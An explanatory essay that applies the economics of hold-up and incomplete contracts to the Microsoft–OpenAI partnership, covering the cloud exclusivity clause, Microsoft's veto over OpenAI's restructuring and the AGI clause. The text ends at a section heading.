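# The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as a case of hold-up and renegotiation

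## What the two companies agreed, and what hold-up means

Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft committed about $13 billion to the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. The two companies then revised their agreement three times, in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Partnerships like this carry a risk that economists call hold-up, in which one party invests in something that is hard to use elsewhere and the other exploits this after signing to extract better terms. Whether that happened here depends on which company needed the other more at each point. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power, while Microsoft needed OpenAI's models because its own research had fallen behind Google's. The label "hold-up" is an economist's reading of events, since few people at either company used the word.

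Microsoft rents out computing power from its data centres through Azure, which competes with Amazon Web Services and Google. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Elon Musk. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches world experts across many fields, in a way that benefits everyone. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors' returns were limited to a negotiated cap, which for the first round was 100 times the money invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI 2019). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, did not expect the cap to constrain Microsoft. In a July 2019 email, which the technology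 news site GeekWire found among court filings, she noted that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure revenue, and so from supplying OpenAI more than from investing in it.

### The three investments

| Year | Microsoft's commitment | What OpenAI received | What Microsoft received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | Capital; supercomputers built jointly on Azure | Exclusive cloud supply; a commercial licence |
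| 2021 | Up to $2 billion | More capital | Continued exclusivity |
| 2023 | $10 billion | Capital, much of it as Azure computing; further custom supercomputers | Azure to run all OpenAI workloads; OpenAI's models across Microsoft's products; nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until repaid |

In the first announcement, Microsoft (2019) said OpenAI had agreed to move its services onto Azure and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling new technology. In a parallel post, OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would have meant changing its focus, so it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" instead. The contract also gave Microsoft a veto over certain "Major Decisions", but no rights to technology developed after AGI.

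The 2021 deal stayed private until January 2023, when Microsoft (2023) announced the third and largest investment and stated that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services. Two people familiar with the terms told Fortune (2023) that much of the deal's value would take the form of computing, which meant time on Microsoft's own machines.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later described in court three sources of income from the three deals. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, they were payments for Azure, a share of profits, and a return on the equity. Microsoft also obtained OpenAI's know-how, the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and a licence that both sides called exclusive even though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology.

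### How hold-up works

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the classic account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They imagine a printer who installs a press to serve a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. The next most interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down to almost $3,500, and the printer will still do better by accepting than by switching publishers. The $2,000 difference between the two publishers' prices is the quasi-rent at risk, which is what the asset earns in the relationship minus what it would earn in its next best use. The larger this difference, the more relationship-specific the investment.

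The printer can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper with no other press available loses a great deal if it misses an edition, so the printer can allege breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues took the phrase "hold up" from the economist Victor Goldberg, who had used it about government regulation. They also distinguished the problem from ordinary monopoly, since it can arise once a printer has installed a press, even if many printers competed for the contract.

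Nobody can write a contract detailed enough to prevent hold-up. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, argued that long-term contracts are necessarily incomplete because people cannot foresee every contingency or work out in advance how to respond to it. Here, a contract is incomplete if it does not settle, in terms a court can apply, what happens in every important case. Sometimes the gap arises because both parties know something, such as that one of them has cut corners, but cannot prove it to a judge. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

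Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, defined ownership as having residual control rights, the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher contracts for a certain number of copies of a book and then discovers that a further print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover this, so the owner of the press decides and can charge for agreeing. Hart (2018) extended the argument from suppliers to financiers. An investor who funds a coal mine fears that its manager will take a large salary or reinvest the profits instead of paying them out, and votes or control rights give the investor some protection. Microsoft was in both positions, as OpenAI's supplier and its largest investor.

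An example with invented numbers shows why hold-up can destroy value as well as redistribute it. A supplier can build a facility for 100 that would be worth 150 inside the relationship and 40 anywhere else. The partner's outside option, what it gets if the two cannot agree, is 0. They cannot fix an enforceable price beforehand, so they bargain after the facility is built and split the gain from agreement equally, as Grossman and Hart assume.

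By that point the builder has already spent the 100, so it does not affect the bargaining. An agreement is worth 150, while failure would leave the builder with 40 and the partner with nothing, so they have 110 to divide. The builder gets its 40 plus half of the 110, or 95, and loses 5 on the project. A builder who foresees this does not build, even though building would have created 50 of value. If the facility were worth 60 elsewhere, they would have 90 to divide. The builder would then receive 60 plus 45, or 105, and would build.

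V is the value inside the relationship, C is the cost, r is the builder's outside option and p is the partner's. The builder receives r + (V − r − p)/2 = (V + r − p)/2, and it builds only if this is at least C. With the numbers above, the facility must be worth at least 50 elsewhere. Each unit increase in p raises that minimum by one unit. A customer who finds a second supplier therefore weakens the first supplier's reason to invest, even if the customer never orders from the second.

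An enforceable price of, say, 120 would have solved the problem, so in the Microsoft case it matters a great deal which promises a court could enforce. Hold-up can also occur when the investment goes ahead. The builder who receives 105 keeps only 5 of the 50 that the project creates, and the partner takes 45. Microsoft kept building for OpenAI through every dispute, which shows that it expected to come out ahead but is only weak evidence of how the two companies divided the gains.

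Economists also disagree about where the losses from hold-up arise. Grossman and Hart assume that renegotiation costs nothing and always ends in an efficient decision, so the whole loss comes from investments made badly or not made at all. Williamson expected costly haggling, and expected both sides to avoid proposing useful changes for fear of losing the gains. Klein and colleagues add that firms pay for standby facilities, or choose less specialised equipment, to avoid being "locked in". Hold-up theory therefore predicts quarrels over terms and a search for second suppliers, but ordinary commercial friction produces them too.

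### From many suppliers to one

Hold-up differs from hard bargaining because it happens after someone has sunk money into the relationship. Before then, a party facing a demanding partner can go elsewhere. Williamson described how a buyer who starts with many possible suppliers ends up in a "bilateral monopoly" once one of them has made investments specific to that buyer. The supplier cannot resell the equipment for what it is worth to this buyer, and the buyer cannot get the same thing from anyone else on good terms. Williamson later called this change the "fundamental transformation".

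The early dealings between Microsoft and OpenAI fit the description closely, though the evidence needs some care. Most of it comes from exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and, as Quartz reported, accused Microsoft of helping them. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, according to Fortune. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the exhibits, describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, so their selection probably overstates Microsoft's power over the company. The Microsoft executives who testified had an interest in understating it.

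In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment. When the contract came up for renewal, Altman complained about Amazon's terms and negotiated $50 million of computing over three years from Microsoft. OpenAI made Azure its primary cloud in November 2016. In summer 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives judged the cost too high and declined, so OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 OpenAI staff were visiting Amazon again.

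Within about two years, OpenAI had used three suppliers and dropped each when the terms or the capacity did not suit it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained to colleagues that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the processors used to train AI models). Scott meant this as a reason to lose interest, but it also aptly describes a supplier with no specific investment, whose customer can leave at little cost and whose equipment can serve somebody else the next day. In 2018, therefore, neither company could have held up the other.

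Google's progress changed Microsoft's mind. In a June 2019 memo asking the board to approve the first billion, Scott warned of "gaps in experience and talent" that would make Microsoft's own programme slow and risky. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott also argued Azure needed a customer at the frontier of AI, whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates preferred to develop the technology in-house, but Nadella and Scott prevailed. In July 2019 OpenAI gave up the freedom to switch cloud providers, which it had readily used before. Within six months the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT.

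By the next two rounds, the companies had already invested a good deal in each other. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". According to Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, Altman told staff in 2022 that they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. Both episodes suggest that OpenAI felt dependent on Microsoft. Neither is hold-up on its own, because nothing in the record suggests that Microsoft had already promised the new money, and an investor may attach conditions to a new investment.

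### What could be used elsewhere

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, listed several kinds of specific assets, including physical equipment, human skills, capacity dedicated to one customer, and assets whose value depends on timing. When the theory is applied to Microsoft's and OpenAI's assets, some of the classifications are debatable.

Microsoft's machines were less specific to OpenAI than they look, because GPUs can train anyone's models. Microsoft described the 2020 supercomputer as a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, in collaboration with OpenAI, unveils AI supercomputer* (2020), the company developed it exclusively to train OpenAI's models, but it could have rented the GPUs to other customers or used them itself. The risk came from the quantity, since that much capacity might have stood idle, or earned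 much less, if OpenAI had left. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. That total is a measure of Microsoft's exposure rather than its quasi-rent, because much of what the money bought would have kept its value without OpenAI.

Microsoft's other investments were harder to redeploy. The $13 billion could pay off only if OpenAI did well. Microsoft had also built OpenAI's models into products across its range, and to replace them it would have had to find or develop a substitute of similar quality. The licence reduced this dependence by letting Microsoft keep using technology it already had, whatever happened to the relationship.

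OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, whom neither company owned. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared to hire him and his colleagues, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to a competitor. Because the researchers could work almost anywhere, the possibility that they would leave threatened both companies and strengthened Altman's position.

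OpenAI's need for computing was specific to Microsoft mainly because switching providers would have taken too long. In early 2023, weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman told Nadella that the service had hit its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Another cloud company could have served them eventually, but couldn't have done so that month. The models could run on other clouds if the software was adapted to different machines, and Amazon moved quickly to offer them once the 2026 amendment allowed it. Until then, they had stayed on Azure chiefly because of the exclusivity clause OpenAI had signed.

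## The case that Microsoft held up OpenAI: cloud exclusivity and the veto on restructuring

The case against Microsoft rests on the exclusivity clause and a veto over changes to OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI granted both in 2019, when it could still have taken its computing elsewhere. By 2025 it had built its products on Azure and needed Microsoft's consent to raise money on the scale it wanted. On this reading, Microsoft charged for its consent, first in computing contracts and then in the October 2025 recapitalisation. That deal turned OpenAI's capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) with ordinary shares.

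### How Microsoft's shortage became OpenAI's

OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to rent machines from another cloud provider, even when Microsoft ran out. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the contracts to decide whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2023 exclusivity agreement ran to 2030 and also obliged OpenAI to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft added capacity. According to court exhibits reported by GeekWire, in January 2023, while OpenAI was turning away tens of millions of people from ChatGPT, Altman told Nadella that the only real reason to rush out a paid version was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity".

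Such a clause is valuable even to a supplier with no spare capacity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose OpenAI could earn 100 from some extra capacity and Oracle would rent it out for 60. OpenAI would gain 40 from the deal, but it needs Microsoft's permission. If OpenAI and Microsoft split the gain equally, Microsoft collects 20 for signing a waiver.

Microsoft did grant waivers. In June 2024 it let OpenAI use servers at a data centre under construction for Oracle in Abilene, Texas. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft would technically rent the servers and pass them on to OpenAI, which let the companies keep calling Microsoft the exclusive provider. That October, after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would do more to find its own data centres and chips. She had already told shareholders that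 Microsoft was moving too slowly. Altman feared that OpenAI would fall behind Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*.

Complaints about slow supply don't show that Microsoft was withholding capacity. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, notes that Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity" generally. Microsoft also had a reason to hesitate about investing more. Metz, Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, reported that Altman asked Nadella for billions more in autumn 2023, and that Nadella was willing until OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with almost no warning. Microsoft then reconsidered, and it may have done so because of the dismissal rather than to extract better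 terms.

The price of computing is also evidence against the hold-up case. In autumn 2024 the companies renegotiated a future contract to reduce what Microsoft would charge, according to a New York Times report summarised in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*. A supplier exploiting a captive customer would normally raise the price.

The best evidence for the hold-up case comes from the CMA, which had access to both companies' internal documents. It concluded that controlling OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". It also found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. But the CMA blacked out most of the examples in the published decision, so outsiders can't judge how often Microsoft applied the pressure or what it got in return.

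Even with a waiver, OpenAI could not have left Azure quickly. FTC staff found a note in OpenAI's public code suggesting that the company was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so. Moving off Azure, with far more users to serve, would probably have been harder.

### From exclusivity to a right of first refusal

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The initial investment was to be $100 billion. The same day, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI* (2025) that it had given up exclusivity over new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. It had also approved OpenAI's plan to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept exclusivity over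 OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's right of first refusal meant that OpenAI had to offer it each new block of demand before going to a competitor. If Microsoft couldn't meet all of it, OpenAI could buy the shortfall elsewhere, except for the API. A shortage at Microsoft therefore no longer stopped OpenAI from growing, which had been the worst feature of the old clause. Microsoft still had an advantage, because a rival cloud company has less reason to prepare a detailed offer if Microsoft can then take the business.

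In its statement, Microsoft also said that OpenAI had made "a new, large Azure commitment", and described the change to exclusivity as part of the same agreement. Under the hold-up interpretation, OpenAI made the commitment in exchange for the waiver. That is plausible, but OpenAI's need for computing was growing so fast that it might have signed a large Azure contract anyway.

The CMA's investigation gave Microsoft a separate reason to relax the exclusivity clause. Eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the regulator that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". In March the CMA cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft when it decided that Microsoft did not control the company. Microsoft may have relaxed the clause partly to get that result, in which case OpenAI benefited from the regulator's pressure on Microsoft.

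The supply problem then eased. Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't want to support ChatGPT training anymore* reported in 2025 that Microsoft had backed out of two large data centre deals that would have supported OpenAI's training, and that Altman said OpenAI was no longer short of computing power. By then the more serious dispute was over OpenAI's structure.

### The veto and the SoftBank deadline

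An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so the other investors could not outvote it. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but confirmed that its approval rights covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation.

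The veto had little effect on OpenAI while it was content with its structure. In December 2024 its board announced a plan to replace the capped-profit company with one that could issue ordinary shares and so raise more money on conventional terms. OpenAI now needed Microsoft's consent to go ahead.

A financing deal then set a deadline for OpenAI's recapitalisation. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the Japanese investment group agreed on 31 March to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. It would invest $10 billion in April whether or not OpenAI recapitalised. In December it would add up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed the recapitalisation by the end of the year, or in certain circumstances by early 2026, and only $10 billion if it had not. So $20 billion, half the total, depended on the recapitalisation. GeekWire overstated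 the threat when it wrote that the funding "could not proceed" without the conversion.

This is the strongest part of the case against Microsoft. OpenAI had spent years building a business inside a legal structure it could not change alone, and it stood to lose $20 billion if talks dragged on past the deadline. Microsoft would also have lost something if the talks failed, because OpenAI would have had less money to spend on Azure and Microsoft's returns would have stayed capped, but it had no deadline and could wait longer.

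In October 2024, two months before it published the plan, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the restructuring to gain more influence. The passage describes hold-up without using the word. The CMA replied that the right was a type of investor protection, and that the way Microsoft "may have used" it was consistent with a high degree of influence. OpenAI's testimony should be discounted somewhat, because it changed its account while it was renegotiating with Microsoft and had an interest in making regulators worry. Earlier in the same investigation, it had said that Microsoft could not even materially influence it, though Microsoft itself later conceded that it could.

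Besides Microsoft's agreement, OpenAI needed that of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied that the nonprofit's assets would still serve their purpose. They won changes of their own. Fortune reported that OpenAI promised California's attorney general it would stay in the state.

By June 2025 the talks with Microsoft had gone badly enough to reach the press. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give. A Reuters story carried by TechCentral cited another report that OpenAI had proposed a 33% stake in return for Microsoft's rights to future profits, and that Microsoft was seeking further concessions. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September and completed the deal on 28 October. According to SoftBank's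 *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, five days before the end of the year.

### The October 2025 ledger

OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, set out most of the new terms.

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | Capped share of profits, with a target of $92 billion | About 27% of the shares, valued at about $135 billion, with no cap |
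| Azure purchases | Existing commitments | A further $250 billion |
| New computing capacity | Microsoft had the right of first refusal | OpenAI could buy from anyone |
| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only, until an expert panel verified AGI |
| OpenAI's structure | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation with ordinary shares |

The deal also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models built after AGI. Within a week, OpenAI used its freedom to buy elsewhere by signing a large contract with Amazon.

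The September memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%, and it fell to 27% because OpenAI issued new shares to new investors. Some coverage wrongly presented the 5.5-percentage-point drop as a concession Microsoft made in the talks. SoftBank's round accounts for most of the change. Investing $40 billion in a company valued at $260 billion beforehand buys 13.3% of the enlarged company, which would reduce a 32.5% stake to about 28.2%. This dilution doesn't make the existing shares worth less if the new investors pay a fair price, because the company now holds their money.

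OpenAI reportedly offered Microsoft a 33% stake in June, and Microsoft settled for 32.5% before dilution. If the report was accurate, holding out for four months won Microsoft no extra equity. Any gain from the veto must have come through the Azure contract or the technology rights, unless OpenAI's June offer already reflected Microsoft's veto power.

### What Microsoft gave up for its shares

According to court filings reviewed by GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Each estimate suited the bank's client, because Microsoft was exchanging a claim on limited profits for a percentage of the company, and a lower valuation meant a larger percentage. If the old claim were worth $60 billion, for example, it would entitle Microsoft to 34% of a company worth $177 billion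 but only 17% of one worth $353 billion.

A 32.5% stake was worth $40 billion to $58 billion by Morgan Stanley's figures and $115 billion by Goldman's. The $135 billion valuation of the diluted stake was based on the $500 billion at which investors were valuing the whole company by the time the deal closed.

The old claim is harder to value. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested. GeekWire reported from the trial that a footnote allowed for a 20% annual increase from 2025. If the increase applied to the whole $92 billion, the figure would reach about $110 billion after one year and $191 billion after four. FTC staff, citing press reports, described the $92 billion as a cap on Microsoft's profits, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called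 it a target. It could be both, since an investor can aim for the most its contract allows.

The $92 billion and the $135 billion measure different things, so the $43 billion difference between them is not the amount Microsoft extracted. The $92 billion was the most that Microsoft could receive, over many years, from future profits that OpenAI might never earn. The $135 billion was an estimate of what shares would fetch in 2025. Those shares can lose value, and both claims could be worth nothing if OpenAI failed, but nothing limits the shares' gains. If OpenAI reached the $1 trillion valuation that Reuters has reported as possible for a stock market listing, a 27% stake would be worth $270 billion before further dilution, well above the old limit even after four annual increases.

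The price of the shares also depended on the deal itself, because investors were paying for a company that was about to drop its profit caps and receive SoftBank's money. To measure what Microsoft gained from its veto, one would need to know what the capped claim would have been worth if the talks had failed and OpenAI had gone without the $20 billion. There is no reliable public estimate of that value, so the size of any hold-up on equity is unknown.

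The $250 billion of Azure purchases is revenue, and Microsoft has to supply computing in return. Microsoft gains only the amount by which its profit on the contract exceeds what it would earn by selling the same capacity to others. That difference may have been small while AI computing was scarce. One cloud company told the FTC, in a document that staff anonymised, that it could resell infrastructure built for its AI partner or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. The contract's main benefit to Microsoft was probably certainty, and to get it Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which GeekWire called a "significant concession".

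### What Microsoft can say in reply

Microsoft can point out that it bargained for the veto in 2019 and paid $1 billion when OpenAI had little to show commercially. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness but a weaker answer to the charge of hold-up, because Grossman and Hart's account of hold-up is about parties using rights they legitimately own. A better reply is that the veto protected Microsoft from being held up itself. Without it, OpenAI could have moved its business into a new company and offered Microsoft whatever it liked for the old claim. The same protection could also let Microsoft hold up OpenAI, and some renegotiation over the exchange was unavoidable.

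Microsoft also took a risk. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce machines from its own researchers. He said the return could just as easily have been zero. But the 2023 contract already rewarded that risk with a possible return of seven times Microsoft's investment. The risk justifies Microsoft in demanding full value for its old claim, but not more.

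A company can hold up a partner without controlling it, as long as it can withhold something the partner badly needs. The regulators' findings therefore help Microsoft less than they appear to. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, meaning that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It cited OpenAI's success in finding other investors and its deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted. FTC staff warned that exclusivity and spending commitments could lock AI developers in as long-term customers, but they made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and they also studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with the AI company Anthropic.

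OpenAI's dependence outlasted the October deal. In a document for prospective investors in March 2026, it warned that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. OpenAI responded, as The Standard reported, that this was a standard legal risk factor. Companies do list remote risks in such documents, but few get much of both their money and their computing from a single partner.

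The strongest evidence against the hold-up case is that OpenAI could threaten Microsoft too. In June 2025 its executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, asking federal regulators to review the contract and campaigning in public, which they regarded as a "nuclear option". US authorities were already examining Microsoft on antitrust grounds, so the threat had some force. Carrying it out would also have hurt OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's signature within months and had little time for a long investigation. The two companies responded to reports of the discussions with a joint statement saying they were optimistic about continuing to work together.

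## The case that OpenAI held up Microsoft: the AGI clause

OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft without help from regulators. Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft had no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when that had happened. The case against OpenAI is that it used the possibility of declaring AGI, a claim no court could easily have checked, to win better terms after Microsoft had already committed itself to the partnership.

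### Microsoft's dependence on the next model

In his "one-way door" testimony about scarce machines, Nadella also said that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core development and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported. He had worried about this since at least April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest a further $10 billion and he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had licensed the operating system for its 1981 personal computer from Microsoft, then a small company, which kept the right to sell it to other manufacturers and eventually earned far more from the PC than IBM did. OpenAI had likewise kept the right to sell its own technology.

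Nadella sounded more confident in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he told a magazine, according to The American Bazaar. He said in court that he had been trying to reassure customers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* also reports his testimony that the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI imploded. Each statement suited its audience, since customers wanted continuity and Microsoft wanted the jury to see how much it had risked. Both can be true, because Microsoft could keep running the models it already had but relied on OpenAI for the next ones, and the AGI clause put its access to those at risk.

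The same crisis produced an estimate of the cost of replacing OpenAI. By the evening after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. GeekWire reported that Microsoft expected to spend $25 billion on absorbing OpenAI's team, which would have matched the employees' pay and their unvested equity (shares promised but not yet earned). That sum is a rough price for Microsoft's outside option, so at that moment Microsoft should have been willing to pay up to about that much, plus the cost of the disruption, to avoid losing OpenAI.

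The offer also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer made the employees' threat to leave more credible. But the employees were willing to move because their company seemed about to collapse. If the board had declared AGI instead, most of them would have had good reason to stay. By October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, matching the employees' equity would also have cost far more. So Microsoft could not count on the 2023 plan to protect it from the AGI clause.

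### Three versions of the clause

| | 2019 contract | 2023 contract, as reported | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval needed for the profit test | OpenAI declared AGI and an independent expert panel verified it |
| Standard | Outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" | The same, plus "sufficient AGI": the ability to generate about $100 billion for investors | A contractual definition that the announcement did not spell out |
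| What Microsoft would lose | Technology developed after AGI | Later models, though accounts conflict | Exclusivity, revenue-share payments and research methods, but not models or products |
| How Microsoft could object | Presumably by suing | By withholding approval or suing | By relying on the panel to reject the claim |

The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The companies took this almost word for word from OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles that OpenAI had not written as a legal test. If the AGI clause had been triggered, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but lost access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite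 Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

Accounts differ on how Microsoft saw the risk in 2019. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) cites unnamed people who said that some executives objected to the clause as arbitrary and unenforceable, but that Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was far behind in AI. The Information reported that executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Either way, Microsoft had little reason to insist on a precise definition, because it thought that AGI would never be achieved or that a court would not enforce the clause if it were.

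The 2023 contract reportedly added a financial test: OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report of this test, which was based on documents that OpenAI gave investors. Wired reported in June 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the contract called this threshold "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have reached it.

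Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that the test favoured Microsoft because OpenAI, which had never made a profit, would remain bound almost indefinitely. This is broadly right, but Thurrott assumed that OpenAI had to earn the profits, while the reported test required only that it be able to earn them. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The threshold may also have been rising, because Microsoft's target return was due to grow each year.

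How much the test protected Microsoft depends on whether OpenAI had to pass it before Microsoft lost anything. The Decoder describes it as an extra condition, in which case the board could no longer cut Microsoft off by itself. TechRepublic describes it as an alternative to a declaration by the board, which would have left the board's original power intact. Microsoft's efforts to remove the clause in 2025 suggest that it still gave the board some power over Microsoft.

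Accounts also conflict on whether Microsoft gained rights to AGI in 2023. Musk's lawyer said in court that it did, according to Luciano-Adams, and The Decoder cites an unnamed source who said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft gained these rights only in the 2025 restructuring. The later date is more likely, because the companies' own announcement in October 2025 presented the rights as new, and Microsoft is unlikely to have spent months negotiating for access it already had. Perhaps the 2023 contract covered any AGI that fell short of the profit test. If Microsoft already had full rights to AGI, it had much less to lose from the clause, and the case against OpenAI is weak.

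A separate term made the clause riskier for Microsoft. Jin's sources said the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Either restriction made it harder for Microsoft to prepare a replacement for the technology that OpenAI might withhold.

### The October 2025 terms

The October agreement set different end dates for two groups of Microsoft's rights. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI before then. Press summaries have often treated the two groups as one. GeekWire, for example, wrote that Microsoft's rights would last through 2032 "regardless".

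"Research" here meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, along with models intended only for internal use or research. It excluded the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of other models, the code for running and fine-tuning them, and data centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, so it could have continued to use and adapt OpenAI's products after AGI. But it might have lost access to the methods OpenAI would use to build the next generation.

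AGI would still have cost Microsoft money, because its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, Azure's exclusivity over the API and OpenAI's revenue-share payments were all due to end at that point. Thurrott put the payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to want a declaration, but it now had to persuade outsiders that it had reached AGI.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to observe limits on computing power that were well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

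The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, and *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out that this left the panel's criteria unclear as well. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival had not changed, but they removed the clause two months later.

### What a court would have had to decide

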